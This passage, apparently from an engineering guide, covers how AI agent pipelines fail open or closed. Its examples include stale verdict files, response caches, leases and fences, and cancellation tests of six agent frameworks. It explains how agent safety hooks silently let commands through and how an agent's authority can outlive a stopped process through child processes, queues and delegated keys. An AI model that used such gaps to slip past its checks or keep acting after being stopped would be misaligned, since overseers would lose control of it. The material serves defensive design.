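The rule also leaves out how long a fault lasts before anyone notices it, which was central to Saltzer and Schroeder's argument. If only 0.1% of invoices are fraudulent, letting one through costs 50 cents on average, a tenth of the roughly $5 it costs to hold one. But suppose suppliers complain within a day when the pipeline holds everything, while nobody notices for 30 days when it lets everything through. For each invoice the agent handles per day, the fault then costs $15 if the check fails open and about $5 if it fails closed. An alert on missing verdicts would remove most of the difference in detection time, so a check that fails open needs one more urgently.

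### Reusing the last good verdict

A pipeline can also fall back on the last valid verdict, at the risk that it is out of date. If a verdict has a 1% chance of changing each hour, the chance that a 24-hour-old verdict is out of date is 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21%, and this rises to just over half after three days.

If the old verdict is "approve" and any change would make the action harmful, this probability can replace q in the cost rule. For the $500 invoice, the break-even value is just under 1%, so an approval can be reused for about an hour. For a $50 refund where delay costs $5, the break-even value is about 9%, so an approval can be reused for roughly nine and a half hours. An approval from the previous night is too old in both cases.

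Reuse suits a verdict about a lasting condition, such as "this supplier is genuine", but not permission to do something once. The job used up Monday's 80 approvals when it made the payments, so reusing them would be unsafe even if they were only a minute old.

RFC 8767 (2020) allows limited reuse of expired data in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. If a DNS server can't refresh an address, it may return the expired one, for a suggested maximum of one to three days past expiry. The server marks the old address as valid for only 30 seconds so that the client soon queries the server again. If the server gets a definite answer that the name no longer exists, it must stop using the old address. Under the same rules, a new "block" verdict in an AI pipeline would cancel an old "approve" at once, while a refusal or an error would leave the old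 verdict usable until its time limit.

RFC 5861 (2010) lets the site that produced a web page decide how long others may serve an old copy when the site returns errors. In one of its examples, the page is fresh for 600 seconds and usable for another 1,200 if there is an error. This arrangement suits verdicts better than the DNS one does, because the step that approves an invoice can estimate better than the payment job can how soon the facts might change, and it can store an expiry time with the approval.

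### A missing score that looked like a verdict

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks and bots (automated visitors). On 18 November 2025 it had its worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a file that it rebuilds every five minutes for its bot detection model to read. A change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, and the file grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than the 200 that the software could accept.

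Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, the program that handles each web request, to a new one. The new proxy hit an error it couldn't handle and returned error pages. The old proxy returned no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero.

Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a scale from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person). Zero means that the system didn't compute a score. But a rule that blocks every score below 30 also blocks zeros, so customers with such a rule would have turned away many real visitors when the system didn't compute scores.

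The old proxy's fault kept people out only because low scores on its scale indicate likely bots. If low scores had indicated the safest visitors, a zero would have let in every bot. Even on the actual scale, a rule that blocks scores from 1 to 29 would have let everyone through, because 0 falls outside that range. The refund pipeline would have the same weakness if it stored a fraud score and used 0 for both "no risk" and "no score". It is safer to use a separate value for a missing score and have the rule check for that value before it compares any numbers.

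Other checks at Cloudflare failed differently on the same day. Access, a service that controls logins to companies' internal applications, showed an error page to anyone it couldn't authenticate, so nobody got in unchecked. People who had already logged in kept their sessions, which amounts to reusing an earlier verdict. The email filter lost one source of data about senders and kept running with less accurate spam detection, and Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers. These outcomes fit the cost rule, because an unchecked login can expose a company's systems, while an extra spam message does little harm.

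Cloudflare explained in May 2026 that its critical systems now keep the last known good configuration where possible, which it calls "fail stale". Where that isn't possible, it has chosen case by case between failing open and failing closed. If the bot detection file is unreadable, the system keeps the old file, and if there is no old file, it lets traffic through. The old file is likely to work, since Cloudflare ended the main part of the November outage by restoring an earlier version.

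### What tools do when a check breaks

Many developers never choose a default, because the tool they use already has one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach hooks, checks or other programs that run at set points, such as just before the agent runs a command. A hook script can block the command by exiting with code 2. Anthropic's July 2025 documentation listed every code except 0 and 2 as a non-blocking error, after which execution continues. *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a 2026 guide, stresses that this includes exit code 1.

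When a Python script crashes, it normally returns exit code 1, the usual sign of failure on most systems, so a policy check written in Python would let the command through. Bash returns 2 for a syntax error, so a typing mistake in a bash hook can block every command the hook guards. The guide *Hook Exit Codes* warns that this can lock a whole session. Whether the same check fails open or closed therefore depends on the script's language, which probably no one intended.

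Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code has had an onFailure setting with the values "continue" and "block". Anthropic lists it for hooks that run a command and hooks that call a web address. Web address hooks continue by default. Anthropic lists no such setting for hooks that call a tool through MCP, a protocol that connects agents to outside services. If the tool returns an error or its server isn't connected, the agent goes ahead. According to claude.nagdy.me, a course on Claude Code, "block" has no effect on command hooks that run in the background or on hooks that run when the agent finishes.

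The setting has no effect if the hook never runs. Anthropic warns that a filter written as "mcp__memory" looks as though it covers every tool on the memory server but matches none of them, so the check never starts and produces no error. Hooks can also have a condition that limits them to certain commands, but Anthropic describes this matching as best-effort and recommends the permission system for any rule that must always hold.

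Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can send each change to an outside service for approval before accepting it. A setting called failurePolicy determines what happens if that service doesn't respond. In the current version of the interface, the default is "Fail", which rejects the change, and the alternative is "Ignore". By contrast, GitHub Actions, which runs tests on proposed code, has failed open. As of 2025, it reported a job skipped because of a condition as a success, so a required check could pass without having run.

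The refund pipeline could easily behave the same way. If the scheduler skips the review because an earlier step failed, a payment job that checks only for reported errors will find none. The job should check that the review finished and produced a verdict for each request.

### How security catalogues classify the fault

MITRE's *CWE-636* defines failing open as falling back, after an error, to a state that is less secure than other available options. MITRE says the usual cause is a wish to "fail functional", which keeps the product running and saves on administration and support. Its example is a network switch that broadcasts traffic to every connected machine when its address table overflows. An attacker can cause this overflow deliberately.

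In August 2026, GCVE's *CWE-636*, a page in a database of vulnerabilities, listed 129 records that cite this flaw. One concerned OpenClaw, the agent program with the vanishing tool call. Its handlers for the chat service Mattermost could fail open when the channel type was missing. This resembles the case of the missing bot score, but with the opposite result. The record duplicated another, so 129 probably slightly overstates the number of distinct faults. The true extent of the problem may still be much larger, because, according to MITRE, people rarely report design flaws publicly.

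OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of the ten main web application security risks, covers the fault in its 2025 list under A10, mishandling of exceptional conditions. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 flaws under that heading, including CWE-636 and CWE-460 (improper cleanup on thrown exception) but not CWE-459, the broader entry for incomplete cleanup. An audit based only on these 24 could therefore check the payment job's default and still miss Monday's file.

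Cloudflare's new fallback for bot detection also matches the wording of CWE-636, since letting traffic through without a score is less secure than blocking it. It is still a sensible choice for most websites. A team that makes a similar choice should write down its estimates of q, L and D, so an auditor can tell a deliberate decision from an oversight.

### The case against failing closed

OWASP's *Principles of security* describes failing safe as an attempt to maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability when something goes wrong. A check that fails closed may protect confidentiality and integrity but reduce availability, sometimes severely. On 5 December 2025, a Cloudflare outage affected customers with about 28% of its web traffic for 25 minutes. Its old proxy had skipped a security rule, as instructed, and then crashed when it looked for the rule's result. Cloudflare (2025) planned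 to replace what it called "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical systems, and expected to let customers choose between failing open and failing closed for some services.

A broad hold also stops valid work. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) ran a smart-home service in which a planning agent gave an assistant a corrupted schedule. With no protection, the assistant sent an average of 13 faulty commands to a lamp after the alarm was raised. Blocking every device command stopped all 13, but also stopped all 10 commands from a separate agent that had never read the schedule. Holding only the actions that the bad schedule could have influenced stopped the 13 and let the 10 through.

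That precision has its own drawbacks. The system needs a record of which agent has read what, and in its least disruptive mode the assistant kept answering questions, basing about 33 answers per run on the bad schedule.

The most serious objection to failing closed is that people switch off a check that gets in their way. During the November outage, Cloudflare's engineers routed two services around the failing proxy and back to an older version, because the older version did less damage. That was reasonable in an emergency, but a shop that does something similar may forget to undo it. Suppose the refund review gives no valid answer on 0.5% of nights. Failing open would leave 30 nights unreviewed over about 16 years, as many as the shop would miss in one month if the review failed closed and an annoyed manager disabled it.

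This is a good reason to keep holds small and give people an approved way past them. A manager who can release one refund has less reason to disable the whole review. The release should require a name and a reason, and cover only that night's run. It also has to work when the main system fails. In November, most Cloudflare customers couldn't log in to the dashboard because the login page depended on a service that was down. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 key internal services, and more than 200 staff practised using such procedures in April 2026.

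The number of refunds the job must hold depends on whether the verdicts are independent. If the agent judges each refund separately, the refusal at item 31 doesn't affect the other 99, and the job can pay the approved ones. If the agent also compares requests to catch duplicates, or works within a nightly budget, item 31 could change the other verdicts, and the job should hold all 100.

A person also has to read the held complaint. The model will probably refuse item 31 again, so a hold that waits for the next run is in effect a denial. With the refund figures in the table and a delay cost of $5 a day, holding is cheaper than paying the refund only for the first two and a half days, so the complaint needs to be read within that time.

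## Writing decision files and caches so that old ones are not reused

The payment job can hold an unreviewed refund only if it can detect that the refund wasn't reviewed. On Tuesday it can't, because Monday's decisions.json is still on disk and looks valid. To fix this, the review program has to cancel Monday's verdicts before it starts reviewing, and the payment job has to check that the file covers Tuesday's requests.

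### The program that writes the verdicts

In the pseudocode below, a scheduler starts the review and gives it a run ID and a list of the night's 100 requests. The review stores each verdict with a hash that changes if the data behind the verdict changes.

```
publish(record):
    write record to a temporary file in the same folder
    flush the temporary file to disk
    rename it to decisions.json
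    flush the folder to disk
    if any of these fails, stop the run and raise an alert

review(run_id, requests):
    publish(run_id, status "running", no entries)
    entries = "not reviewed" for every request
    status  = "complete"
    for each request:
        data  = the request, its order record and the refund policy
        reply = the model's answer about data
        if reply contains a valid verdict:
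            entries[request] = the verdict and hash(data)
        else:
            entries[request] = "refused" or "failed"
            status = "refused" or "failed"
            leave the loop
    publish(run_id, status, time written, expiry time, entries)
```

The first call to publish replaces Monday's verdicts with a record that contains none, so the payment job can't act on the old ones. Deleting the file would also work, but the record lets an engineer see that a run began.

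The temporary file prevents other programs from reading half-written verdicts. According to the Linux manual's *rename(2)*, renaming a file over an existing one replaces it atomically, so a program that opens decisions.json gets either the whole old file or the whole new one. This works only within one filesystem, so the temporary file goes in the same folder as decisions.json. On NFS network drives, a rename can succeed but still report an error if the server crashes right after the rename. The program writing the file should then check decisions.json for its own run ID.

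Linux keeps recent changes in memory for a while, and a flush forces them onto the disk. The Linux manual's *fsync(2)* warns that flushing a file doesn't guarantee that the folder's entry for it has reached the disk, so the folder needs its own flush. Microsoft's SQL Server flushes the folder whenever it creates, renames or deletes a file, as BobDorr explained in *SQL Server Linux* (2022). If the review skipped the folder flush and the power failed just after 01:00, the machine could restart with Monday's file back in place.

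Many programs already replace files atomically, but this alone would not help Tuesday's customers. If the rename fails, or the run stops before reaching it, the old file survives intact. That suits a configuration file, but not a list of payments that have already gone out. Once the review has published its "running" record, a later failure leaves that record in place, and it authorises no payments.

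The second call to publish also runs after a refusal. Without it, a refusal, a crash and a slow run would all leave "running" on disk at 02:00. The job would hold the refunds in all three cases, but the engineer on call would have to work out from the logs whether to read item 31 or restart a machine.

### The program that reads them

```
pay(run_id, requests):               # both come from the scheduler
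    file = decisions.json, read once
    hold every request and raise an alert if:
        the file is missing or unreadable
        its run ID is not run_id
        its status is not "complete", "refused" or "failed"
        the time now is before it was written or after it expires
        it does not list every request exactly once
    for each request:
        data = the request, its order record and the policy as they are now
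        if hash(data) is not the stored hash: hold it
        else if the verdict is "approve":     pay it
        else if the verdict is "block":       leave it unpaid
        else:                                 hold it
```

The job that reads decisions.json has to get the expected run ID and the list of requests from another source. Otherwise, it compares the file's run ID with itself, so the check passes even when the file is stale, and it can't detect requests that are missing from the file.

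*My design record ruled out agent-to-agent messaging*, a developer's account of a personal system, describes a small version of this. Several agents each write a file about one of the developer's jobs or projects, and another program combines the files into a daily briefing. That program checks the files against a list of everything it should cover and opens the briefing with the state of each item, so a missing file shows up as a gap. The developer had also tried passing messages between agents, but one send reported success even though the receiving session had stopped listening two hours earlier.

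Each request has its own hash because with a single hash for the whole queue, one customer's edit would hold up all 100 refunds. Both programs have to compute the hash from the same fields in the same order, and leave out fields that can change without affecting the refund, such as the time somebody last opened the order. Otherwise the hashes will never match, and the job will hold every refund.

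It helps to include the refunds already paid on the order in the hash. Paying a refund then changes the hash, so if the job crashes and rereads the same valid file at 02:05, it holds the requests it has already paid instead of paying them again. This protection is only partial, since the order record may lag behind the payment service.

The job accepts the statuses "refused" and "failed" only because this shop's verdicts are independent of each other. Otherwise it should insist on "complete".

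### Tuesday with and without the measures

Suppose the review starts at 01:00 and stops at the first refusal, as it originally did. The agent approves request 12 for $50, and at 01:40 the customer raises the amount to $500.

| Time | Original programs | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | The review starts. Monday's 80 approvals stay on disk. | The review replaces Monday's file with a "running" record. |
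| 01:10 | The model refuses item 31. The program exits without writing anything. | The program publishes 24 approvals, 6 blocks, 1 refusal and 69 entries marked "not reviewed". |
| 01:40 | The change to request 12 has no effect on the file. | The change means that request 12 no longer matches its stored hash. |
| 02:00 | The job finds a readable file with 80 approvals. | The job finds tonight's run ID, the status "refused" and 100 entries. |
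| 02:01 | The job has paid Monday's customers another $4,000. | The job has paid 23 of Tuesday's customers $1,150 and held 71 requests for a person. |

If the program continued to item 32 in a new conversation and reviewed the rest without trouble, only requests 12 and 31 would have to wait.

If the review never starts, or crashes before it cancels anything, the job finds Monday's file, whose run ID doesn't match. If the machine crashes at 01:10, the job finds the "running" record. In both cases the job holds all 100 refunds, which costs about $400 at the earlier estimate of $4 per delayed refund.

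### What still gets through

Suppose a manager spots a mistake in the policy a few seconds after 02:00, when the job is halfway through its payments, and deletes decisions.json. The job has already read the file, so it keeps paying. A job that kept the file open and read it line by line would also keep paying, because a deleted file continues to exist until the last program using it closes it, according to the Linux manual's *unlink(2)*. The job could check the file again before each payment, which would cut the time in which it can miss a deletion to a fraction of a second, but closing that gap completely requires a fence at the payment service.

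Expiry times depend on clocks. If the review machine's clock is an hour fast, its verdicts last an hour too long, although a job that reads them soon after they are written will detect that their timestamps are later than its own clock. The risk is greater when a job works out its own run ID from the date. If its clock is a day slow, on Tuesday it will look for Monday's run ID, and will find it if Tuesday's review hasn't started. If it also looks up the request list by date, the run ID, list and expiry checks will all pass, and only the record of refunds already paid can stop a second payment. This is a good reason to have the scheduler issue the run ID.

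A hash covers only the data that goes into it. In the earlier example of invoice 4711, adding the vendor to a blocklist does not change the invoice, so a hash of the invoice stays the same. The designer can include the blocklist entry in the hashed data, but must anticipate the need to do so.

A first attempt that was presumed dead may also resume and rename its file over the second attempt's. The job will reject that file because its run ID doesn't match, but the second attempt's good verdicts will have been overwritten. Putting the run ID in the filename prevents the overwrite, provided that no program simply opens the newest file.

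### Make and TensorFlow Extended

The build tool *make* deletes files less readily. With its .DELETE_ON_ERROR setting on, it deletes a file after a failed step only if the step had begun to change it, according to GNU's *Errors in Recipes*, so it would have left Monday's decisions.json in place. This is safe in *make* because it runs the whole chain, and once it fails to build a file, it runs no step that depends on that file. The shop's payment job runs on its own timer, whether or not the step that writes decisions.json succeeded.

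The shop could follow *make*'s example and start the payment job only after the review has finished. The checks would still be useful if somebody started the job by hand. GNU's *Interrupting or Killing make* also recommends writing to a temporary file and then renaming it, because no cleanup runs if *make* crashes or receives a signal it can't catch.

In TensorFlow Extended (TFX), a toolkit for machine learning pipelines, a component called the Evaluator judges a new model and writes a file named BLESSED or NOT_BLESSED, as TensorFlow's *tfx.v1.types.standard_artifacts.ModelBlessing* describes. Another component, the Pusher, deploys the model, but TensorFlow states that it won't do so without the blessing. In the sample code, the Pusher receives the Evaluator's output from the same pipeline instead of opening a file at a fixed path, so there is no obvious way for it to use a blessing from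 an earlier run.

TFX can also deliberately look up the most recent blessed model, using the tool described in TensorFlow's *tfx.v1.dsl.experimental.LatestBlessedModelStrategy*. Sample code in TensorFlow's *The InfraValidator TFX Pipeline Component* gives the Evaluator an earlier model as a baseline for judging the new one. Reusing an old verdict this way is safe because it only sets the standard for comparison and doesn't authorise anything.

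NOT_BLESSED is useful because it distinguishes a rejection from a missing verdict. Lightrun's *Evaluator behavior when no thresholds configured*, a copy of a user's bug report, describes a setup with no thresholds in which the Evaluator wrote neither a BLESSED nor a NOT_BLESSED file. TensorFlow's example runs the Pusher only if the model's "blessed" value equals 1, which should prevent such a model from being deployed. A condition that ran the Pusher unless it found NOT_BLESSED would deploy the model. The blessing is also an optional input to the Pusher, so a developer can build a Pusher that never receives the Evaluator's verdict.

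### A patch identifier for AI code reviews

DPDK, an open-source project for fast network software, has a script that asks a model to review patches (proposed code changes). On 3 July, Hemminger (2026), in *[RFC] review-patch*, reported that the script had presented findings about an old revision of a patch as current. The script had also searched the model's prose for headings, so it counted an "Errors" heading as an error even when the model went on to discard the finding below it.

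Hemminger proposes stamping each review with an identifier that Git computes from the patch. The identifier changes whenever the code in the patch changes, but not when somebody regenerates the patch with a new date or version label. A refund's hash should work roughly the same way. The model also has to return its findings as JSON and quote a line of the patch for every error or warning. If the line isn't in the patch, the script moves the finding to an "unverified" list.

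Checking the quoted line catches some stale findings but misses an important kind. When a cleanup step is missing, the model is instructed to quote the line that opens or allocates the resource. If the programmer adds the cleanup in the next revision, that line is still there, so the old finding passes the check. The identifier could expose the stale finding, but the script only prints the identifier, and another program has to compare it with the current revision. The script also computes the identifier from the patch it is given, even if the model was shown a different one. In the proposal's test mode, which loads a saved reply, an old reply gets the new patch's identifier.

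The proposal handles a reply it can't parse better than the old script does. It asks the model once more and then reports a warning, so an unusable review doesn't count as clean, but a build system that stops only on errors would still let the patch through. The code also checks only that the reply is a JSON object, without requiring a list of findings, so a refusal such as {"summary": "I can't review this patch."} would count as a clean review. A required field for whether the review took place would help.

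### Validating each stage before saving its output

*Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines* (Asthana, DeLuca and Patel, 2026) applies similar rules to every stage of a pipeline. Each stage declares which earlier results it needs and what format its output must have. The software gives the model only those results, checks the output against the format, and saves it to an append-only store if it passes. If the output fails, the model tries again with the same input and the error message. When the retries run out, the software raises an error that includes the last attempt, so a person can correct the output and let the pipeline continue.

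The paper compares this design with a single long prompt and with the same stages run in a fixed order, where a failure means rerunning every stage from the failed one onward. The two tasks were diagnosing a fault in a computer cluster and fixing bugs in two Python files. Each version ran ten times with GPT-4, and recovery was measured by removing a required field from one stage's output. The figures are average token counts.

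| | Single prompt | Fixed order | Validated stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, normal run | 904 | 2,553 | 2,716 |
| Diagnosis, recovery | 904 | 1,632 | 436 |
| Debugging, normal run | 703 | 2,181 | 2,225 |
| Debugging, recovery | 703 | 933 | 460 |

Validated stages use far fewer tokens to recover from a failure, but splitting the task up uses more tokens than this saves. On the diagnosis task, they use 1,812 more tokens than a single prompt in a normal run and save 468 per failure, so they would need about four failures per run to break even. Without deliberate sabotage, 2 of 100 stage executions failed, or about one failure in every ten five-stage runs. All three versions got every answer right.

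The better argument for the design is that later stages never see an output that failed its check. In the refund pipeline, this would stop a malformed verdict but not Monday's file, which is correctly formatted. Asthana and colleagues describe a store keyed by stage, and an audit record with a timestamp but no run ID or hash of the inputs. Unless each run has its own store, Tuesday's payment stage could retrieve Monday's review output. Adding the run ID to the key would fix that, and an append-only store would then keep both nights' verdicts for an auditor.

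### Response caches

A cache of the model's answers can undermine most of the measures above. Suppose the review cancels Monday's file and queries the model about request 17, but gets an answer cached last week under an older policy. The review writes that answer into Tuesday's file with Tuesday's run ID, a matching hash and a new expiry time, so the payment job can't detect that the answer is old. The program that writes the file should therefore record when the model produced each verdict and count the expiry time from then.

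The first defence is the cache key, the label under which the cache files an answer.

| Part of the key | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Model and its settings | The shop changes models and keeps getting the old one's verdicts |
| Full prompt, tools and output format | An answer to one question goes to another |
| Policy version | A request gets a verdict under last month's rules |
| Request number and order record | Two customers who send the same complaint share a verdict |
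| Run ID, for permission to act once | A refund approved on Monday comes back approved on Tuesday |

A cache key can omit part of the request, as in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many model providers. An older copy of its code on git.kvant.cloud builds the key from a fixed list of parameters and ignores any others, although the project describes its exact-match caches as using a hash of the whole request. A 2026 fix to LiteLLM, shown on the performance-tracking service CodSpeed, adds parameters of OpenAI's Responses API to such a list. Before the fix, two requests that differed only in one of those parameters would presumably have shared a cached answer. If that parameter held the refund policy, the answer would have stayed the same after the policy changed.

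It is safer to build the cache key from every field in the request and then remove the few that can't affect the answer. If someone forgets to remove a field, the pipeline makes an unnecessary model call, which shows up on the bill. With a list of fields to include, like LiteLLM's, a missing field can make the pipeline reuse a wrong verdict without anyone noticing.

If the developer has put several models in a group, the older code also replaces the model's name with the group's name. This saves money when the models are interchangeable. But if the shop switches its group from one model to another to get better judgements, it may keep receiving the old judgements from the cache.

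Even with a well-designed key, two different requests can get the same hash, because a hash is shorter than the data it is computed from. Docs.rs' *liter-llm 1.1.0* describes a cache that stores the full request with each answer and returns the answer only if the stored request matches the new one. Accidental collisions are extremely unlikely at 100 refunds a night, but storing the request also lets an investigator see what produced each answer.

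A semantic cache doesn't require an exact match. It returns the answer to the most similar earlier request, if the two are similar enough. LiteLLM warns that this fails badly with agents. Refund requests are risky because they follow a template, so "request 3107, $50, worn shoes" is very close to "request 3108, $50, torn shoes". A pipeline that makes payments shouldn't use a semantic cache.

Refusals, errors and truncated answers need a separate caching rule. A cache that saves every response with status 200 will also save Claude's refusals and truncated answers. Rewriting the prompt changes the cache key and gets a new answer, but if the provider fixes its classifier, the key stays the same and the cache keeps returning the old refusal. Saving a server error is worse, because every retry sends the same request and gets the saved error back.

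The program should cache an answer only after the whole reply has arrived and it has marked the step as complete. It should record the refusal in the decision file, where the payment job can read it. Asking about item 31 again takes only one model call a night, so caching the refusal would save little. Each cache entry should also include the name of the model that answered, in case it was a substitute.

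When runs share a cache, one run can reuse another's old verdicts. Suppose an engineer aborts a review after 30 requests because the policy was wrong, deletes decisions.json, corrects the policy and restarts. If the cache keys don't include the policy, the new run gets its first 30 verdicts from the aborted run. A separate pipeline using the same cache could get them too. Starting every key with the pipeline's name and policy version prevents both problems, and changing the version stops the pipeline from using any of its old entries.

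Model providers' own caches mostly carry a different risk. OpenAI's prompt cache reuses the processing of the start of a prompt, and the model still writes a new answer. A cache miss makes the request slower and more expensive but doesn't bring back an old verdict.

The software that runs a model keeps similar intermediate results in blocks of memory, and stopped requests have left those blocks occupied. vLLM's *[BugFix] Eagerly abort cancelled final-step requests* describes a case in vLLM, a widely used program of this type. If a user cancelled a request during its last step, vLLM treated it as completed. In setups where one group of machines reads the prompt and another writes the answer, the first group then kept the blocks for a handover that never happened, until a timeout released them. This wasted memory, but the commit message doesn't mention any wrong answers.

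A more alarming report is probably mistaken. VulDB's *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource* reports a user's claim that vLLM reuses blocks from finished or cancelled requests without clearing them, so one customer's conversation can appear in another's answer. The user reported reproducing the fault in all ten runs. But GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) marks the vulnerability as disputed and notes that the proposed patch didn't fix it. A third party suggested that the answers differed because vLLM groups requests that arrive together, which changes the rounding in its calculations.

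## Stopping work that is already under way

Deleting decisions.json doesn't stop a payment job that has already read it. To stop the payments, a manager has to revoke the run's permission to pay, and the system has to guarantee that once it confirms the stop, nothing will accept further actions from that run.

The guarantee that payments have stopped can start only at the confirmation, because some payments are already on their way when the manager presses the button. If the job pays two refunds a second and the stop takes three seconds, six more customers get their money, and recovering it is a separate task. The confirmation is useful if it comes after the last payment that the service will accept, and more useful if it also lists the refunds that went out. A confirmation sent as soon as the manager presses the button shows only that the system received the request.

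*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) applies much the same standard to agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. Once the caller learns that a run has stopped or timed out, no further effect of that run may land. An effect lands when the tool can no longer take it back by itself, for instance when it sends the request that captures a payment. A stopped worker may therefore keep computing, as long as none of its effects land.

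### Permission that lapses by itself

An "off" signal can disarm a run if a person or a working program sends it. A program won't send it if it has crashed or has mistaken an empty refusal for an answer, and the signal can also get lost on the network. In all of these cases the payment job stays armed, because it pays until it is told to stop.

A lease reverses that default. The job may pay only while it holds a permission that lapses after, say, 30 seconds, and a supervising program keeps renewing the permission while the run is healthy. If the supervisor crashes or the network fails, the renewals stop and the permission lapses. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) makes this point about access keys that expire without a regular heartbeat, a signal that the controlling program is still running. Such keys limit how long an agent keeps its authority after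 losing its controller. At two refunds a second, a 30-second lease limits the loss to 60 refunds, or $3,000.

A shorter lease lowers that figure but is more likely to lapse by accident. That risk also depends on how often the lease is renewed. Suppose a run lasts 30 minutes and 1% of renewals fail, independently of each other. If the supervisor renews a 30-second lease every 20 seconds, a single failure lets it lapse, and the chance of at least one failure in 90 renewals is 60%. If it renews every 10 seconds, two renewals in a row have to fail, and the chance drops to about 2%. Real network failures cluster, so 2% is an underestimate.

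Lease renewals should also depend on progress in the work, not just on the process being alive. Many programs renew the lease from a background thread, which runs alongside the main work. If the model refuses item 31 and the main loop gets stuck on the empty reply, that thread can keep renewing the lease for hours. It is safer to renew only after the program has recorded a valid result, and to make the lease long enough to cover the slowest normal item.

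### A worker that freezes for 45 seconds

A fence fixes a weakness in leases. Suppose the shop numbers its payment runs, and the worker for run 41 freezes just after checking its lease. Virtual machines occasionally freeze, as do programs that run short of memory.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | Run 41 gets a 30-second lease. |
| 02:00:10 | Run 41 checks the lease, finds 20 seconds left and prepares to pay refund 3107. Its machine then freezes for 45 seconds. |
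| 02:00:30 | The lease lapses. |
| 02:00:35 | The supervisor has waited five more seconds in case the clocks disagree. It tells the payment service to reject any run below 42, and starts run 42. |
| 02:00:40 | Run 42 pays refund 3107. |
| 02:00:55 | Run 41 resumes and sends its own payment for refund 3107. The payment service compares 41 with 42 and rejects it. |

Without the comparison at 02:00:55, the customer would get $100, even though run 41 checked its lease and the supervisor waited for the lease to lapse. A second check just before the payment would make this rarer, but the machine could still freeze between the two. The fence works because the payment service makes the comparison when the request arrives, however long the request was delayed.

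If both runs label the payment with the same key, an idempotent payment service would also catch this duplicate. The service would not help if the manager had corrected the policy in the meantime and run 42 had blocked refund 3107, because run 41's late payment would then be the first for that refund. The fence would still reject that payment.

The order of events at 02:00:35 matters because if the payment service received run 42's number only with that run's first payment, a late request from run 41 could be accepted before then. The service also has to compare the numbers and accept the payment in a single operation, or the minimum could change between the two steps. The numbers have to increase with each run, because a random run ID can show whether decisions.json belongs to tonight's run but not which of two runs is newer.

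The same fence lets the manager stop run 41 without replacing it. The supervisor raises the minimum to 42 but doesn't start a new run. It doesn't need a reply from run 41's workers and doesn't have to find them, which is useful because some may be hard to locate.

### What outlives a stopped process

Zhu and Wang list the things that can keep an agent's authority in effect after the process that started them has ended. The table shows how the main ones apply to the refund pipeline.

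| What remains | In the refund pipeline | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Child process | A helper working through its share of the refunds | End it along with its parent, and fence its payments |
| Queued job | Thirty payment messages waiting for a worker | Make workers check the run number before they act |
| Timer | The 02:00 job, or a retry due in ten minutes | Disable the timer, then deal with any job it has already started |
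| Webhook, a web request that a service sends when something happens | A courier's notice that shoes have come back, which triggers a refund | Check the run number when the notice arrives |
| Reservation | Money set aside at the payment service, awaiting a final instruction | Cancel it, or refuse to turn it into a payment |
| Delegated credential | An access key that the agent gave to a second agent | Revoke the key and every key made from it |

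Three checks can all be correct and still miss work that an agent has already handed off. In an example that Zhu and Wang use, a controller gets a successful reply to its cancellation, revokes the agent's access token and sees the local process exit. None of these checks covers a queue that had already accepted a message from the agent. A remote worker reads that message and turns a reservation into a real effect.

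A remote worker may be serving more than one run, so stopping a run shouldn't kill everything it touched. If the shop's refund agent and its invoice agent share a worker, stopping the refunds shouldn't delay the supplier invoices. Zhu and Wang let the worker continue only if it switches to a permission that doesn't depend on the stopped run. The new permission has to cover the same operation and nothing wider, or the worker could keep using the old run's authority under a new name.

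### What six agent frameworks do

Even inside one process, cancelling a run may not stop its work. In July 2026, Khan reported tests of six open-source frameworks, five in Python and one in JavaScript. Each test ran a tiny workflow with no language model. The workflow's tool added a line to a log instead of sending a payment, so Khan could see whether the line appeared after the stop. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure and got the same results in at least three environments.

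| Framework and version | Cancel a tool on a worker thread | Cancel a pure async tool | Timeout | Resume after a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Effect lands late | Stops | Effect lands late | Earlier effect repeats |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Effect lands late | No result | Stops | No repeat |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Effect lands late | Stops | Effect lands late | No repeat |
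| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Effect lands late | Stops | Async tool stops; framework rejects a timeout on a synchronous tool | No repeat |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Effect lands late | No result | Caller waits past the deadline and the effect lands | No result |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Does not apply | Effect lands late | Effect lands late | Earlier effect repeats |

The first two columns differ because of how Python runs the tool. Async code pauses whenever it waits for something, and Python can raise a cancellation error at that point. Python can't interrupt a tool on a worker thread this way, so cancelling frees the caller but the thread keeps running. In Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, the framework can't interrupt even async code. LangGraph.js acknowledged the cancellation, but the tool's action still took effect afterwards.

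The OpenAI SDK runs ordinary synchronous functions on a worker thread by default, so whether a customer gets a refund after the manager cancels may depend on whether the refund function is declared "async". A developer could easily miss this. But interrupting an async tool doesn't recall a payment request it has already sent.

Khan ranks late effects below the other failures because each stop lets through only the one effect in progress. This ranking is fair if every tool call pays one refund. But a tool might accept the whole list of 80 approvals and loop through it, which the framework still treats as a single call. If the manager cancels after the tenth payment, the thread could pay the other 70 customers a total of $3,500. Such a loop should check for a stop before each payment, and each payment should still go through a fence.

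The timeouts varied more. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no run timeout, so Khan set a deadline in Python. In both, the caller got the timeout error and the effect occurred later. A supervisor that reads "timed out" as "did not happen" would then order the refund again. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished, so its caller missed the deadline and the effect still occurred. The OpenAI SDK refuses to put a timeout on a synchronous tool, which is inconvenient but accurately reflects what the framework can enforce.

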